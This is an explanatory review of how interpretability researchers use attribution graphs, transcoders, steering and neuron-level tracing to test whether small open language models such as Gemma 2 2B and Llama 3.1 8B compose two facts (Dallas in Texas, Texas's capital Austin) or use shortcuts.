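# Two-Hop Factual Recall in Small Open Language Models: Composition and Shortcuts

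## The Dallas question and the tools for looking inside a model

Two-hop factual recall is a language model's ability to answer a question that depends on two linked facts. The standard example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable model continues with "Austin". A person working this out would need to know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, but "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

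A model could arrive at "Austin" in two ways. It could do roughly what the person does, forming some internal representation of Texas and using it to recall the capital. Or it could go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", for example because the two cities' names appeared together often enough in its training text. Both routes produce the same word, so the answer alone does not show which one the model used.

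Much of the vocabulary comes from Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* A question like the Dallas one is a two-hop query. It names the head entity (Dallas) but not the bridge entity (Texas), which connects the head to the answer entity (Austin), the correct output. In symbols, one relation takes the head to the bridge, $r_1(e_1) = e_2$, and another takes the bridge to the answer, $r_2(e_2) = e_3$, so the answer is $r_2(r_1(e_1))$. A latent answer is one that the model gives without writing out any reasoning first.

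Composition means reaching the answer by first representing the bridge entity and then using that representation to recall the second fact. Both steps are required, because a model might well represent Texas on reading "Dallas", since the two are closely associated, and still produce "Austin" without using that representation.

A shortcut path is any route from the question to the answer that does not pass through a representation of the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues trace shortcuts to two kinds of regularity in training text. In a subject-object shortcut, the head and the answer appear together so often that the head predicts the answer whatever the question asks. In a relation-object shortcut, the wording of the relation favours a common answer whatever the head is. For example, "the capital of the state" might favour a few much-discussed capitals.

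### What a transformer does with the prompt

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and it updates this list through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention reads from the current position and earlier ones and adds what it gathers to the current position's stream; information has no other way of getting from one position to another. The MLP (short for "multi-layer perceptron", a block of simple units known as neurons) reads the stream at one position only and adds its result back at that same position. Writing $x^{\ell}$ for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$:

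$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

In the Dallas prompt, the model predicts the answer at the final token, "is", just after "Dallas". To compose the two facts, it could derive Texas from Dallas in the layers at the "Dallas" position, carry Texas to "is" through attention, and combine it with "capital" in later layers there to give Austin. Other arrangements are possible; for instance, Texas might first appear at "is". The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that MLPs often retrieve facts while attention moves information between positions, so the MLPs are the natural place to look for the factual steps. A model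 goes through its layers only once per output token, so the Texas step has to come early enough to leave layers for the capital step.

Every part of the model adds its output to the residual stream, so a Texas representation and a direct route from Dallas can both raise the logit for "Austin". A model can use both routes at once, so it often makes sense to ask how much each contributes.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

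For one prompt, an attribution graph maps which internal parts of a model contributed to which others and to the predicted word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind most of the graphs of the Dallas prompt.

A single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units for such a map. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLPs with a transcoder, which is trained to compute roughly the same output using features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature is a direction or unit that is active on a recognisable kind of text, such as mentions of Texas. Its encoder vector determines what it responds to in the residual stream, and its one or more decoder vectors determine what it adds when active. Training penalises total feature activity and any difference between the transcoder's output and the real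 MLP's. People then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them most and the tokens they promote.

Transcoders come in two designs. The features of a per-layer transcoder write only to the output of their own layer. The features of a cross-layer transcoder can write to the outputs of their own layer and all later ones, so its reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a sum over that layer and everything before it:

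$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds those features' decoder vectors for layer $\ell$. Keeping only the term $\ell' = \ell$ gives a per-layer transcoder.

The choice between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders affects how many steps a graph contains. Models often repeat a piece of information layer after layer to keep it strong, and a per-layer transcoder has a separate feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features with per-layer transcoders, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features at layer 1. With 10 million features in each design, they report an average path from input to output of 3.7 steps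 for per-layer transcoders and 2.3 for cross-layer ones. Shorter paths are easier to read, but a cross-layer transcoder produces them by having a different causal structure from the model's own, which is a drawback when studying how many steps the model takes.

Once a transcoder is available, the researcher runs the original model on the prompt, records the attention patterns (how strongly each position reads from each other position) and the scaling factors applied in the normalisation steps, and holds both fixed. At every layer and position, the researcher also computes the part of the MLP output that the transcoder does not reproduce and adds it back as an error node, which contributes to the sums but cannot be interpreted. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the local replacement model, and its output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's.

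Fixing attention and normalisation leaves only linear operations between one feature and the next, so the contribution of each to each has an exact value. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the edge between them is the source's activation times a linear weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

For cross-layer features the weight is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{c_s,\,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

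Here $W_{\text{dec},\,s}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},\,t}$ is what the target responds to. The matrix $J$ describes how the fixed attention and the residual stream carry the source's output from its position $c_s$ to the target's position $c_t$ and layer $\ell_t$. The weight is larger when the arriving signal more closely matches what the target responds to.

A target feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. A feature that raises the logit of "Austin" is usually called a "say Austin" feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has activation 5 and a weight of 0.4 onto this feature, while a Dallas feature has activation 8 and a direct weight of 0.1. The Texas feature then contributes 2.0 and the Dallas feature 0.8, so both routes contribute, but the one through Texas contributes more.

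Besides features, the graph has nodes for the input tokens, the errors and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, only outgoing ones, so a backward trace stops when it reaches one. Because attention is held fixed, the graph shows what moved between positions but not why attention moved it.

A raw graph is unreadable, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning starts by dropping the signs of the edges and scaling each node's incoming edges so that they sum to one. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these scaled edges, then

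$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the strength of every path between two nodes, however long, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. By default the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output logits. That typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so the researcher groups features with related meanings (several that respond to Texas in different contexts, for example) into a supernode and treats them as one. This grouping is manual and partly a matter of judgement. On the finished map, composition appears as a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut path as one that gets to Austin without touching Texas.

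### Checking the map by steering and patching

The graph describes the replacement model, so its implications for the original model are hypotheses until someone intervenes on the original and checks what changes. Feature labels do not remove the need for this test. In an example that Anthropic researchers published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in May 2026, two features were active on the same token, in similar middle layers, and both looked like features for the colour green. Inhibiting one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect on the answer.

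Steering means setting chosen features or neurons to a multiple of their normal activation and watching the output. A multiple of 0 switches a feature off, and a negative multiple pushes it in the opposite direction. Researchers often have to use negative multiples before the output changes much. They also often use values well above a feature's usual range when injecting one that was not active on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the chosen features capture only part of the mechanism, so a small change leaves the rest working. Steering shows what a representation can do when pushed hard, but not how much it did on the unmodified prompt.

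Cross-layer features complicate steering because one feature writes at many layers. Suppose that its effect at layer 3 partly results from its effect at layer 2. Adding a change at both layers would then count it twice. Constrained patching gets round this. The researcher picks a range of layers, works out once what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the altered feature, clamps them to those values, and lets the model compute freely only after the range ends. No knock-on effects occur inside the range. (Iterative patching, the alternative, recomputes features inside the range and so lets knock-on effects through, at the risk of errors that build up with each recomputation.)

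Constrained patching makes some confirmations nearly automatic. If the graph has an edge from Dallas to Texas, turning Dallas down almost has to turn Texas down, because the experiment uses the same fixed attention and the same encoder and decoder vectors that produced the edge. The informative effects are the later ones, on "say Austin" and on the output.

Activation patching replaces an internal state with the state from another prompt to see how the output changes. It doesn't require a transcoder. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the experiment as two prompts and three runs. For the Dallas question, a researcher could run "the capital of the state containing Oakland is" and save the internal states, run the Dallas prompt as a baseline, and then run the Dallas prompt again with one saved state in place of its own. If the output moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento", that saved state carried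 information that affects which answer the model gives.

The residual stream at the "Oakland" position presumably represents both Oakland and California, so swapping all of it could produce "Sacramento" either through composition or through a shortcut from the city. A patch that tests composition has to change the state without changing the city.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the patch also matters. Copying a state from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the original state. The two tests give different results when either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, because corrupting just one of them changes nothing. This may happen in two-hop recall when composition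 and the shortcut are both active. Corrupting the Texas representation could leave the answer "Austin" unchanged, and a researcher who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that the representation had played no part. To separate an effect that passes through an intermediate component from a direct effect, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, in which a patch affects only one chosen downstream component.

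### The result on Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied these methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. In their graph of the Dallas prompt, Dallas features feed Texas features, which combine with a "say a capital" group to raise "Austin". A separate edge runs directly from Dallas to "say Austin". Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and made the model output other state capitals. When the researchers inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from the matching Oakland prompt, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that a representation of the state can determine the answer, but it does not measure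 how much of the ordinary "Austin" output came through Texas. The researchers never claimed that all of it did, and wrote that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning. They also selected this prompt as a success, and their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Open models and the circuit-tracer library

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. But they can work on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The most important ones for the Dallas question are Google's Gemma 2 2B ("2B" means roughly two billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

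The main public tool is circuit-tracer, an open-source library for making attribution graphs and steering the features in them. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as Anthropic Fellows, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can make and explore graphs. For a given prompt, the library traces back from the most likely next tokens, using enough to cover 95% of the probability but no more than ten. It supports constrained and iterative patching, and uses iterative by default. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, used the library to repeat the Dallas study on Gemma 2 2B and also found a Texas step.

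Which models a researcher can trace depends on which transcoders exist. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours to train on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The time rises steeply with model size, so ready-made transcoders save a lot of computing. The library offers both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, but only per-layer ones for Qwen3, which it covers from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A difference between a cross-layer Gemma graph and a Qwen3 graph may therefore come from the transcoder rather than the model. The 2026 package listing for *circuit-tracer* adds per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters, but has none for Llama 3.1 8B. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studies that model without transcoders, tracing circuits through the raw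 neurons.

### Three views of the evidence

The composition view is that the model works out the bridge entity and uses it. Hanna and colleagues read their Gemma result this way. The shortcut view is that much of the answer comes from direct associations that skip the bridge entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) gives this view some support, with evidence that direct recall has more influence in weaker models and on harder queries. The sceptical view is that present tools cannot reliably distinguish composition from shortcuts, because a transcoder that closely matches a model's activations may still use a different mechanism, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

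## Attribution graphs of Gemma 2 2B: the case that the model passes through Texas

The strongest evidence for composition in a small open model comes from Gemma 2 2B. It began with one hand-annotated graph of the Dallas prompt. Researchers have since steered the model on that prompt in several ways and run automated studies of more than a hundred similar questions.

### From "Dallas" to "Austin" in the graph

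Hanna and colleagues link to an annotated graph on Neuronpedia that keeps 22 feature nodes, 19 of which the annotator sorted into five groups. Each node belongs to one layer and one token position, so a reader can follow the computation from word to word. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25.

| Group | Active at the word | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| capital | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| state | "state" | 0, 6 |
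| Texas | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| say a capital city | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |
| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 18, 19 |

The Texas features are active at "Dallas", one word before the model has to answer. The earliest is in layer 4, which leaves 21 layers to recall the capital.

The six Texas features, spread from layer 4 to layer 20, probably repeat the same information rather than represent six steps, as with the Copenhagen features in the Zagreb prompt. Repetition is likely because the graph that Hanna and colleagues link to uses per-layer transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, not the cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features that they describe using.

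The layer-20 Texas feature appears at both words, which is some evidence that information about Texas is also present at "is". Attention may have carried it there, or the MLPs at "is" may have computed the state again.

The other half of the question starts at the word "capital", where a group of mostly early features responds to the word itself. The four "say a capital city" features at "is" are active when the name of a capital is about to come, and they raise the logits of such names. Three of the four are in layers 16, 17 and 21, after the last of the "capital" features, as one would expect if the "capital" features lead to the "say a capital city" features.

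At "is", a push towards capitals in general combines with a push towards Texas. Austin gets both, while Albany gets only the first and Houston only the second. The annotator named no group "say Austin", but an ungrouped layer 23 feature at "is" comes late enough to be a "say Austin" feature. On a reworded prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, found that Gemma activates Texas features and then "say Austin" features, alongside paths that run directly from Dallas to Austin.

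### Steering the groups

Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, suppressed two of the groups separately. Gemma completed the prompt with "Texas" when the "capital" group was suppressed, and with "Albany", the capital of New York, when the "Texas" group was suppressed. Lin also added a California feature that had not been in the graph, and the model answered "Sacramento".

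These are the mistakes that composition predicts. When the capital step fails, the state is still there and the model names it. When the state goes missing, the model still produces a state capital, but the wrong one. If Gemma went straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", there would be no obvious reason for it to switch to New York's capital when its Texas features went down. (Why it picks New York rather than some other state is unclear.)

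The "Texas" answer is the weaker half of this evidence because Texas is a natural word to come up after Dallas, and it was already Gemma's fourth most likely output on the reworded prompt, at 4.1%, before any steering. Lin gives neither the multipliers nor the resulting probabilities, and describes the outcome as strong evidence rather than proof.

Hanna and colleagues replaced Texas with California, as in the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value, using constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. On the reworded prompt, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely output at 30.3%.

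The swap was also fairly specific. The probability of "not", the second most likely output beforehand, stayed at 7.7%, and that of "the" fell only from 5.3% to 4.1%. An intervention that disrupted the model in general would have changed these as well. But "Austin" still came third, even with the Texas group driven well below zero. Some of its support must have come either from a route that doesn't use Texas or from Texas information that the chosen features missed.

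### The same test on a hundred capitals

One prompt is limited evidence, especially one that researchers already knew to work. Few others have been studied this way because annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini annotate the graphs for 100 prompts of the same form. Fifty had a US state as the bridge entity, as in "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is", and fifty had a country, as in the prompts about Toronto and Munich.

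The graphs were generated with circuit-tracer and the Gemma Scope per-layer transcoders. They were pruned at a threshold of 0.4, which keeps nodes accounting for about 40% of the influence on the output, compared with 80% by default. This left roughly 40 to 80 nodes per graph, and 42 features in the Dallas graph.

GPT-5 mini first wrote a line or two describing each feature, based on five text excerpts on which the feature is strongly active and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. It then sorted the descriptions into named supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features and adding any others in batches. A last pass merged duplicates, renamed unclear groups and dropped irrelevant ones. The procedure costs about five cents per graph.

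One feature in the Dallas graph was labeled "Texas (state)". It is active on mentions of Texas and of its cities and counties, and it promotes "Texas", "TX" and "Texan". Another is active on "Dallas" and on local names such as the *Dallas Morning News*. A "say capital city" feature is active on small words like "in" and "the" before a location, and promotes Washington, Beijing and Canberra. A feature for capital in the financial sense was also active, though it doesn't fit the question.

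In 97 of the 100 graphs, the pipeline produced a supernode for the bridge entity. The researchers checked the other three themselves. In two, bridge features were present but GPT-5 mini had failed to group them, and in one the pruned graph contained none. So for 99 of the 100 prompts, bridge features were not just active but among the few dozen nodes with the most influence on the output. The remaining prompt may have had weaker bridge features that pruning removed.

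GPT-5 mini could have added the Texas step from its own knowledge of geography, which is certainly sufficient. It was given the prompt and Gemma's top three predictions while grouping the features, and its instructions favoured keeping any group that looked like an intermediate reasoning step. But the instructions also required group names to come from the feature descriptions. Patel and colleagues also tested the pipeline on 15 graphs of other prompts that people had annotated by hand. Given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, a language model picked out the feature that belonged to the group 93% of the time for the pipeline's groups, compared with 67% for the human groups and 10% by chance. Coherent labels can still fail to describe the mechanism, as the researchers found on arithmetic prompts. However, it is hard to label a feature that promotes "Texas", "TX" and "Texan"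 as anything other than Texas.

The rule for counting a success is a bit loose. The researchers matched group names to the name of the bridge entity and removed false matches by hand, but a "say Texas" group would count just as a "Texas" group does. The bridge and the answer can also share a name. For the prompt about Cancun, the bridge is Mexico and the answer is Mexico City, so a "Mexico" group might belong to either step. This would affect a handful of countries but would not change the overall result.

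Patel and colleagues then steered the bridge groups by constrained patching. Setting a group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability. Both effects appeared on prompts Gemma gets right and on those it gets wrong.

Multiplying a feature by zero or two keeps it much closer to its normal activity than multiplying it by −4 or 10, so these results are a better guide to the ordinary computation. On the prompts Gemma answered wrongly, it had represented the right state or country but failed to name its capital, and strengthening that representation moved it towards the right answer. The first hop had apparently worked, and the error came from either the second hop or some other route that overrode it.

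The size of these effects is hard to judge because Patel and colleagues plot them prompt by prompt without stating an average. They also do not give Gemma's accuracy on the 100 prompts or report a comparison in which they steered randomly chosen features.

### Probe prompting

A feature description based on text from a large corpus can be a poor guide to what the feature does on a particular prompt. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) instead label features by their behaviour on a few closely related prompts, called probes. For the Dallas question, a language model wrote five probes, including "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin".

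For each feature, the researchers record the word at which it is most active in each probe, then use fixed rules to label the feature from the resulting pattern. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes counts as a detector for that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that consistently peaks on function words, such as "is" or "the", gets a "say" label, named after a neighbouring content word that it appears to promote. Features that are active throughout the probes count as relational, and most of the rest count as broader concepts. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

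The probes help clarify, for example, the role of one feature in layer 20. On the Dallas prompt, it is active only at "is", so it could look like a detector of that word. On the probes, it is active at "is", "the" and "as", most strongly just before the word "capital", so the rules label it "say capital".

Birardi and Paulo used a cross-layer transcoder. Their graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma completes with "Austin" at 30.1%, contained 1,182 features. The method placed 458 of them in eight groups: capital, state, Texas, Dallas, Austin, "say capital", "say Texas" and "say Austin". A different transcoder and a different way of labelling therefore recover the same stages as the human annotation, along with a "say Austin" group that the human annotation lacked. The "say Texas" group also helps to explain Lin's first result, since its features could produce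 "Texas" once the model is no longer pushed towards naming a capital. The probes mention Texas by name, so the search was certain to include it, but it could still have found no matching features.

Two scores measure how much of the graph the groups cover. Completeness is the share of input to the nodes in the reduced graph, weighted by influence on the output, that comes from grouped features. It was 0.83 for the automated graph and 0.70 for the human-annotated one. Replacement is the share of the influence running from the prompt to the output that flows through grouped features. It was 0.53 for the automated graph and 0.30 for the human-annotated one. The comparison is not fair, because the automated graph keeps over 20 times as many features and the two graphs use different transcoders. Even so, almost half of the influence runs outside the automated graph's 458 features. Neither score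 can distinguish a path through Texas from a direct one, since Dallas and Austin both have their own groups.

The next test swapped groups between prompts. In the prompts for the other 49 states, each prompt's own groups were suppressed and groups from the Dallas graph were boosted. The answer became "Austin" for 40 of the 49 states. The human-made groups produced "Austin" for 38 states with far fewer features, and a control with shuffled labels produced it for none. Boosting the 100 most influential features in the Dallas graph, regardless of their labels, produced it for six.

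These totals overstate the effect of the Texas group, because Birardi and Paulo count a success if any of seven combinations of groups works. Some combinations include features for Austin itself, which could make the model say "Austin" without the Texas features. The results for each kind of group on its own are more useful. The researchers tested every ordered pair of states and three other kinds of two-hop query, always suppressing the old entity's features at −2 and boosting the new one's at 20. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the new answer.

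| Query (head, bridge, answer) | Swaps | Head only | Bridge only | Answer only | Bridge and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, state, capital | 2,450 | 8.3 | 24.1 | 19.8 | 43.6 |
| Character, book, author | 90 | 8.9 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 66.7 |
| Product, company, founder | 132 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 16.7 | 34.1 |
| Painting, painter, first name | 90 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

For capitals, swapping only the state features redirected the answer about three times as often as swapping only the city features. The gap was wider for books. When the researchers replaced the features for one book with those for another and left the author features unchanged, Gemma named the new book's author in 63% of cases. Replacing the author features directly worked only 10% of the time. When a state or book swap succeeds, the model itself carries out the second hop from the bridge entity the researchers supplied,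 as composition requires.

The swaps have hardly any effect for the paintings and only a small one for the products. Birardi and Paulo attribute some of the failures to groups that are not specific enough. For instance, a swap from Vermont to Kansas made the model name Hutchinson, which is in Kansas but is not the capital. The scoring is also generous, because it accepts the new answer, or one distinctive word of it, anywhere in the continuation.

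The low figures for head entities are not evidence against shortcuts. Boosting another city's features leaves the original city's name in the prompt, where attention can still read it, so a direct route that starts from the name might be unaffected by the swap.

In one control, Birardi and Paulo applied the same multipliers to randomly chosen features, matched in number and layer. The original capital disappeared from the output in 83% of runs, against 93% for the labelled features, but the new capital appeared in under 5%. Almost any large disturbance can therefore remove an answer, while very few can produce a particular one. This matters for every suppression experiment in this area. The fall in the correct answer's probability when Patel and colleagues set the bridge group to zero is weaker evidence than the rise when they doubled it. Likewise, Lin's second result is interesting because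 "Albany" is a state capital, whereas the loss of "Austin" alone would have meant little.

### What a causally active bridge group proves

Strengthening the bridge features in Gemma raises the probability of the right capital, and replacing them with another state's features can produce that state's capital. These results rule out the general explanation that the features are active only by association and go unused. A two-billion-parameter model can therefore represent an entity that the prompt never names and use it to choose the answer.

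How much of the answer depends on it is a separate question, and a little arithmetic shows why steering leaves it open. Let $T$ be what the Texas group contributes to the logit of "Austin" at its normal activation, $D$ the contribution of direct routes from Dallas, and $R$ everything else. If the researcher multiplies the Texas group by $m$, the logit is roughly

$$z_{\text{Austin}}(m) = mT + D + R$$

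Setting $m = 0$ subtracts $T$ from the logit, and setting $m = 2$ adds it. The logit moves in the predicted direction whenever $T$ is positive, whatever the size of $D$. Steering therefore moves the logit in the same direction whether Texas contributes ten times as much as the shortcut ($T = 3$, $D = 0.3$) or a tenth as much ($T = 0.3$, $D = 3$).

With a large multiplier, even a modest contribution can overturn an answer, because at $m = -4$ the logit falls by $5T$. In the experiment by Hanna and colleagues, the probability of "Austin" fell about fivefold while that of "not" stayed about the same, which corresponds to a drop of about 1.6 in the logit. If the Texas features caused the whole drop, $T$ would be about 0.3, enough to make "Austin" only around 1.4 times as likely as it would be without them. This estimate is very rough, because the later layers are not linear and the patch covered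 only layers 16 to 21, so it misses anything Texas contributed in earlier layers. But it shows that a complete change of answer is compatible with the bridge normally playing a small role.

The milder test by Patel and colleagues would be a much better basis for estimating $T$ if they had reported how far the probabilities moved and how often the top answer changed. Their description fits a drop in the correct answer's probability from 60% to 55% when the bridge group is set to zero just as well as a drop to 5%.

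## The same steps in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3

The Gemma evidence comes from a single model and depends on transcoders, which may not work the way the model does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora and three colleagues at Stanford and the research lab Transluce changed both things at once. They traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version of Meta's model trained for chat, using the model's own neurons and no transcoder. (Patel and colleagues have since rerun their capitals pipeline on Gemma's raw neurons, which changes only the method.)

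### Tracing neurons with RelP

Arora's team argues that neurons seemed to be poor units of analysis partly because of where earlier comparisons measured them. In each layer, Llama's MLP computes about 14,000 neuron activations, then mixes them into a shorter vector that it adds to the residual stream. The earlier comparisons used the numbers in that vector. On a grammar task, circuits built from the activations before mixing were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the mixed vector.

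The other change was the attribution rule, RelP, which scores how much each neuron contributed to the output. In a purely linear model this would be easy: multiply the neuron's activation by the slope of the output with respect to it. A transformer is not linear, so RelP makes it behave linearly around one prompt:

1. Run the model on the prompt as usual and record every activation.
2. Hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors fixed at their recorded values, as in a transcoder graph.
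3. Do the same for the curved part of the neurons' activation function. Llama uses $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ is a number between 0 and 1, and RelP treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant.
4. Work backwards once from the output to get all the slopes, halving the slope wherever the model multiplies two signals together.

The halving corrects a double count. Each Llama neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream $x$, so with $s$ as the frozen constant its activation is

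$$h = s\,(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

Suppose the readings are 3 and 2 and $s = 0.5$, so $h = 0.5 \times 3 \times 2 = 3$. Multiplying each reading by its slope gives each a contribution of 3, for a total of 6, which is twice the activation. Halving each contribution to 1.5 gives the correct total of 3. With this correction, the contributions at any layer of the residual stream add up to exactly the output the researcher wants to explain.

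The score of a neuron with activation $v$ is then

$$\text{RelP}(v) = v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $m$ is the sum of the five highest logits. For the connection between two neurons, the same calculation uses the second neuron's activation in place of $m$ and blocks any path through other MLPs, so that it measures only the direct effect.

These graphs have no error nodes because the neurons account for the whole MLP output. But like transcoder graphs, they don't show how the model computes its attention patterns, because RelP holds attention fixed.

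The researchers tested RelP on the grammar task, in which the model chooses a singular or plural verb. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. For the capital questions, they used steering instead.

### Twenty-three neurons out of 257

The team wrote 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the next word had to be the answer. In each case they kept the neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of $m$. They also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active on every dataset and at many positions, and so carried no information about the task.

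For Dallas, this left 257 neurons. All of them already had automatically generated descriptions from earlier work at Transluce. A language model had written 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and the researchers had kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activity. Arora's team read these descriptions, chose 23 neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted those neurons into six groups. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

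| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| state | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

The steps occur in the order that composition would require. Texas appears directly after Dallas, the push towards naming a capital comes in the later layers, and Austin comes at the very end. The groups also match the ones that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a match the researchers call striking.

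That match is weaker than it looks, because the 23 neurons were chosen by their descriptions. Anyone who knows the Claude result and reads 257 descriptions from a prompt about Dallas, states and capitals will probably find a few that fit each group. The other 234 neurons, over 90% of the circuit, aren't assigned to any group, and some of them could belong to a shortcut path.

Some of the labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so the "Dallas" group is already partly about the state. The description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un".

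In addition, $m$ sums five logits, and "Texas" is itself one of Llama's likelier answers to this question. A Texas neuron could therefore enter the circuit by raising the logit for "Texas" without raising the one for "Austin".

### Steering the groups, and one neuron

Steering is better evidence than the neuron descriptions because it tests whether the neurons affect the output. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a single number between −4 and 4 in the original model. This changed the top answer for every group except "state", each time in the direction the group's label suggests. When they suppressed the Texas group, Llama still named state capitals, but those of other states.

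The Texas group here has only two neurons, so a very small part of the model can determine which state's capital it outputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B made the same kind of mistake when researchers suppressed their Texas features, but the result here does not require a transcoder. The researchers do not compare it with steering randomly chosen neurons, though random steering in Gemma rarely produced a particular new capital.

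The failure of the "state" group is ambiguous. Llama may rely very little on the word "state" here, or other neurons among the 257 may carry the same information.

Most of these results concern one question. To test all 50, the researchers took the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23 (L23/N8079). Its description is the word "is" when it refers to state capitals. They varied its activation from zero to twice the normal value and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. In most questions, varying this one neuron's activation was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state.

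The researchers take this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals internally. It does show that the state's name is readily available to the model in most of the questions, even at settings much weaker than −4. But a model that went straight from Dallas to Austin could behave the same way if it also associated Dallas with Texas, and a neuron that favours capitals over states determined which of the two it gave. The two explanations differ on whether changing the state changes the capital. In Llama, the evidence on this comes from the Texas group on the Dallas question.

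### Removing the hand-picking

The same four researchers, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, later automated the grouping, which answers part of the objection about selection. For each neuron they compute which words of the prompt drive it and which of the likely answers it raises or lowers. If two neurons have similarity $a$ on the first measure and $b$ on the second, their overall similarity on that prompt is

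$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

or zero if either is negative. The procedure averages this over the prompts in which both neurons appear, sorts the neurons from all 50 questions into 64 groups, and has language models write the labels.

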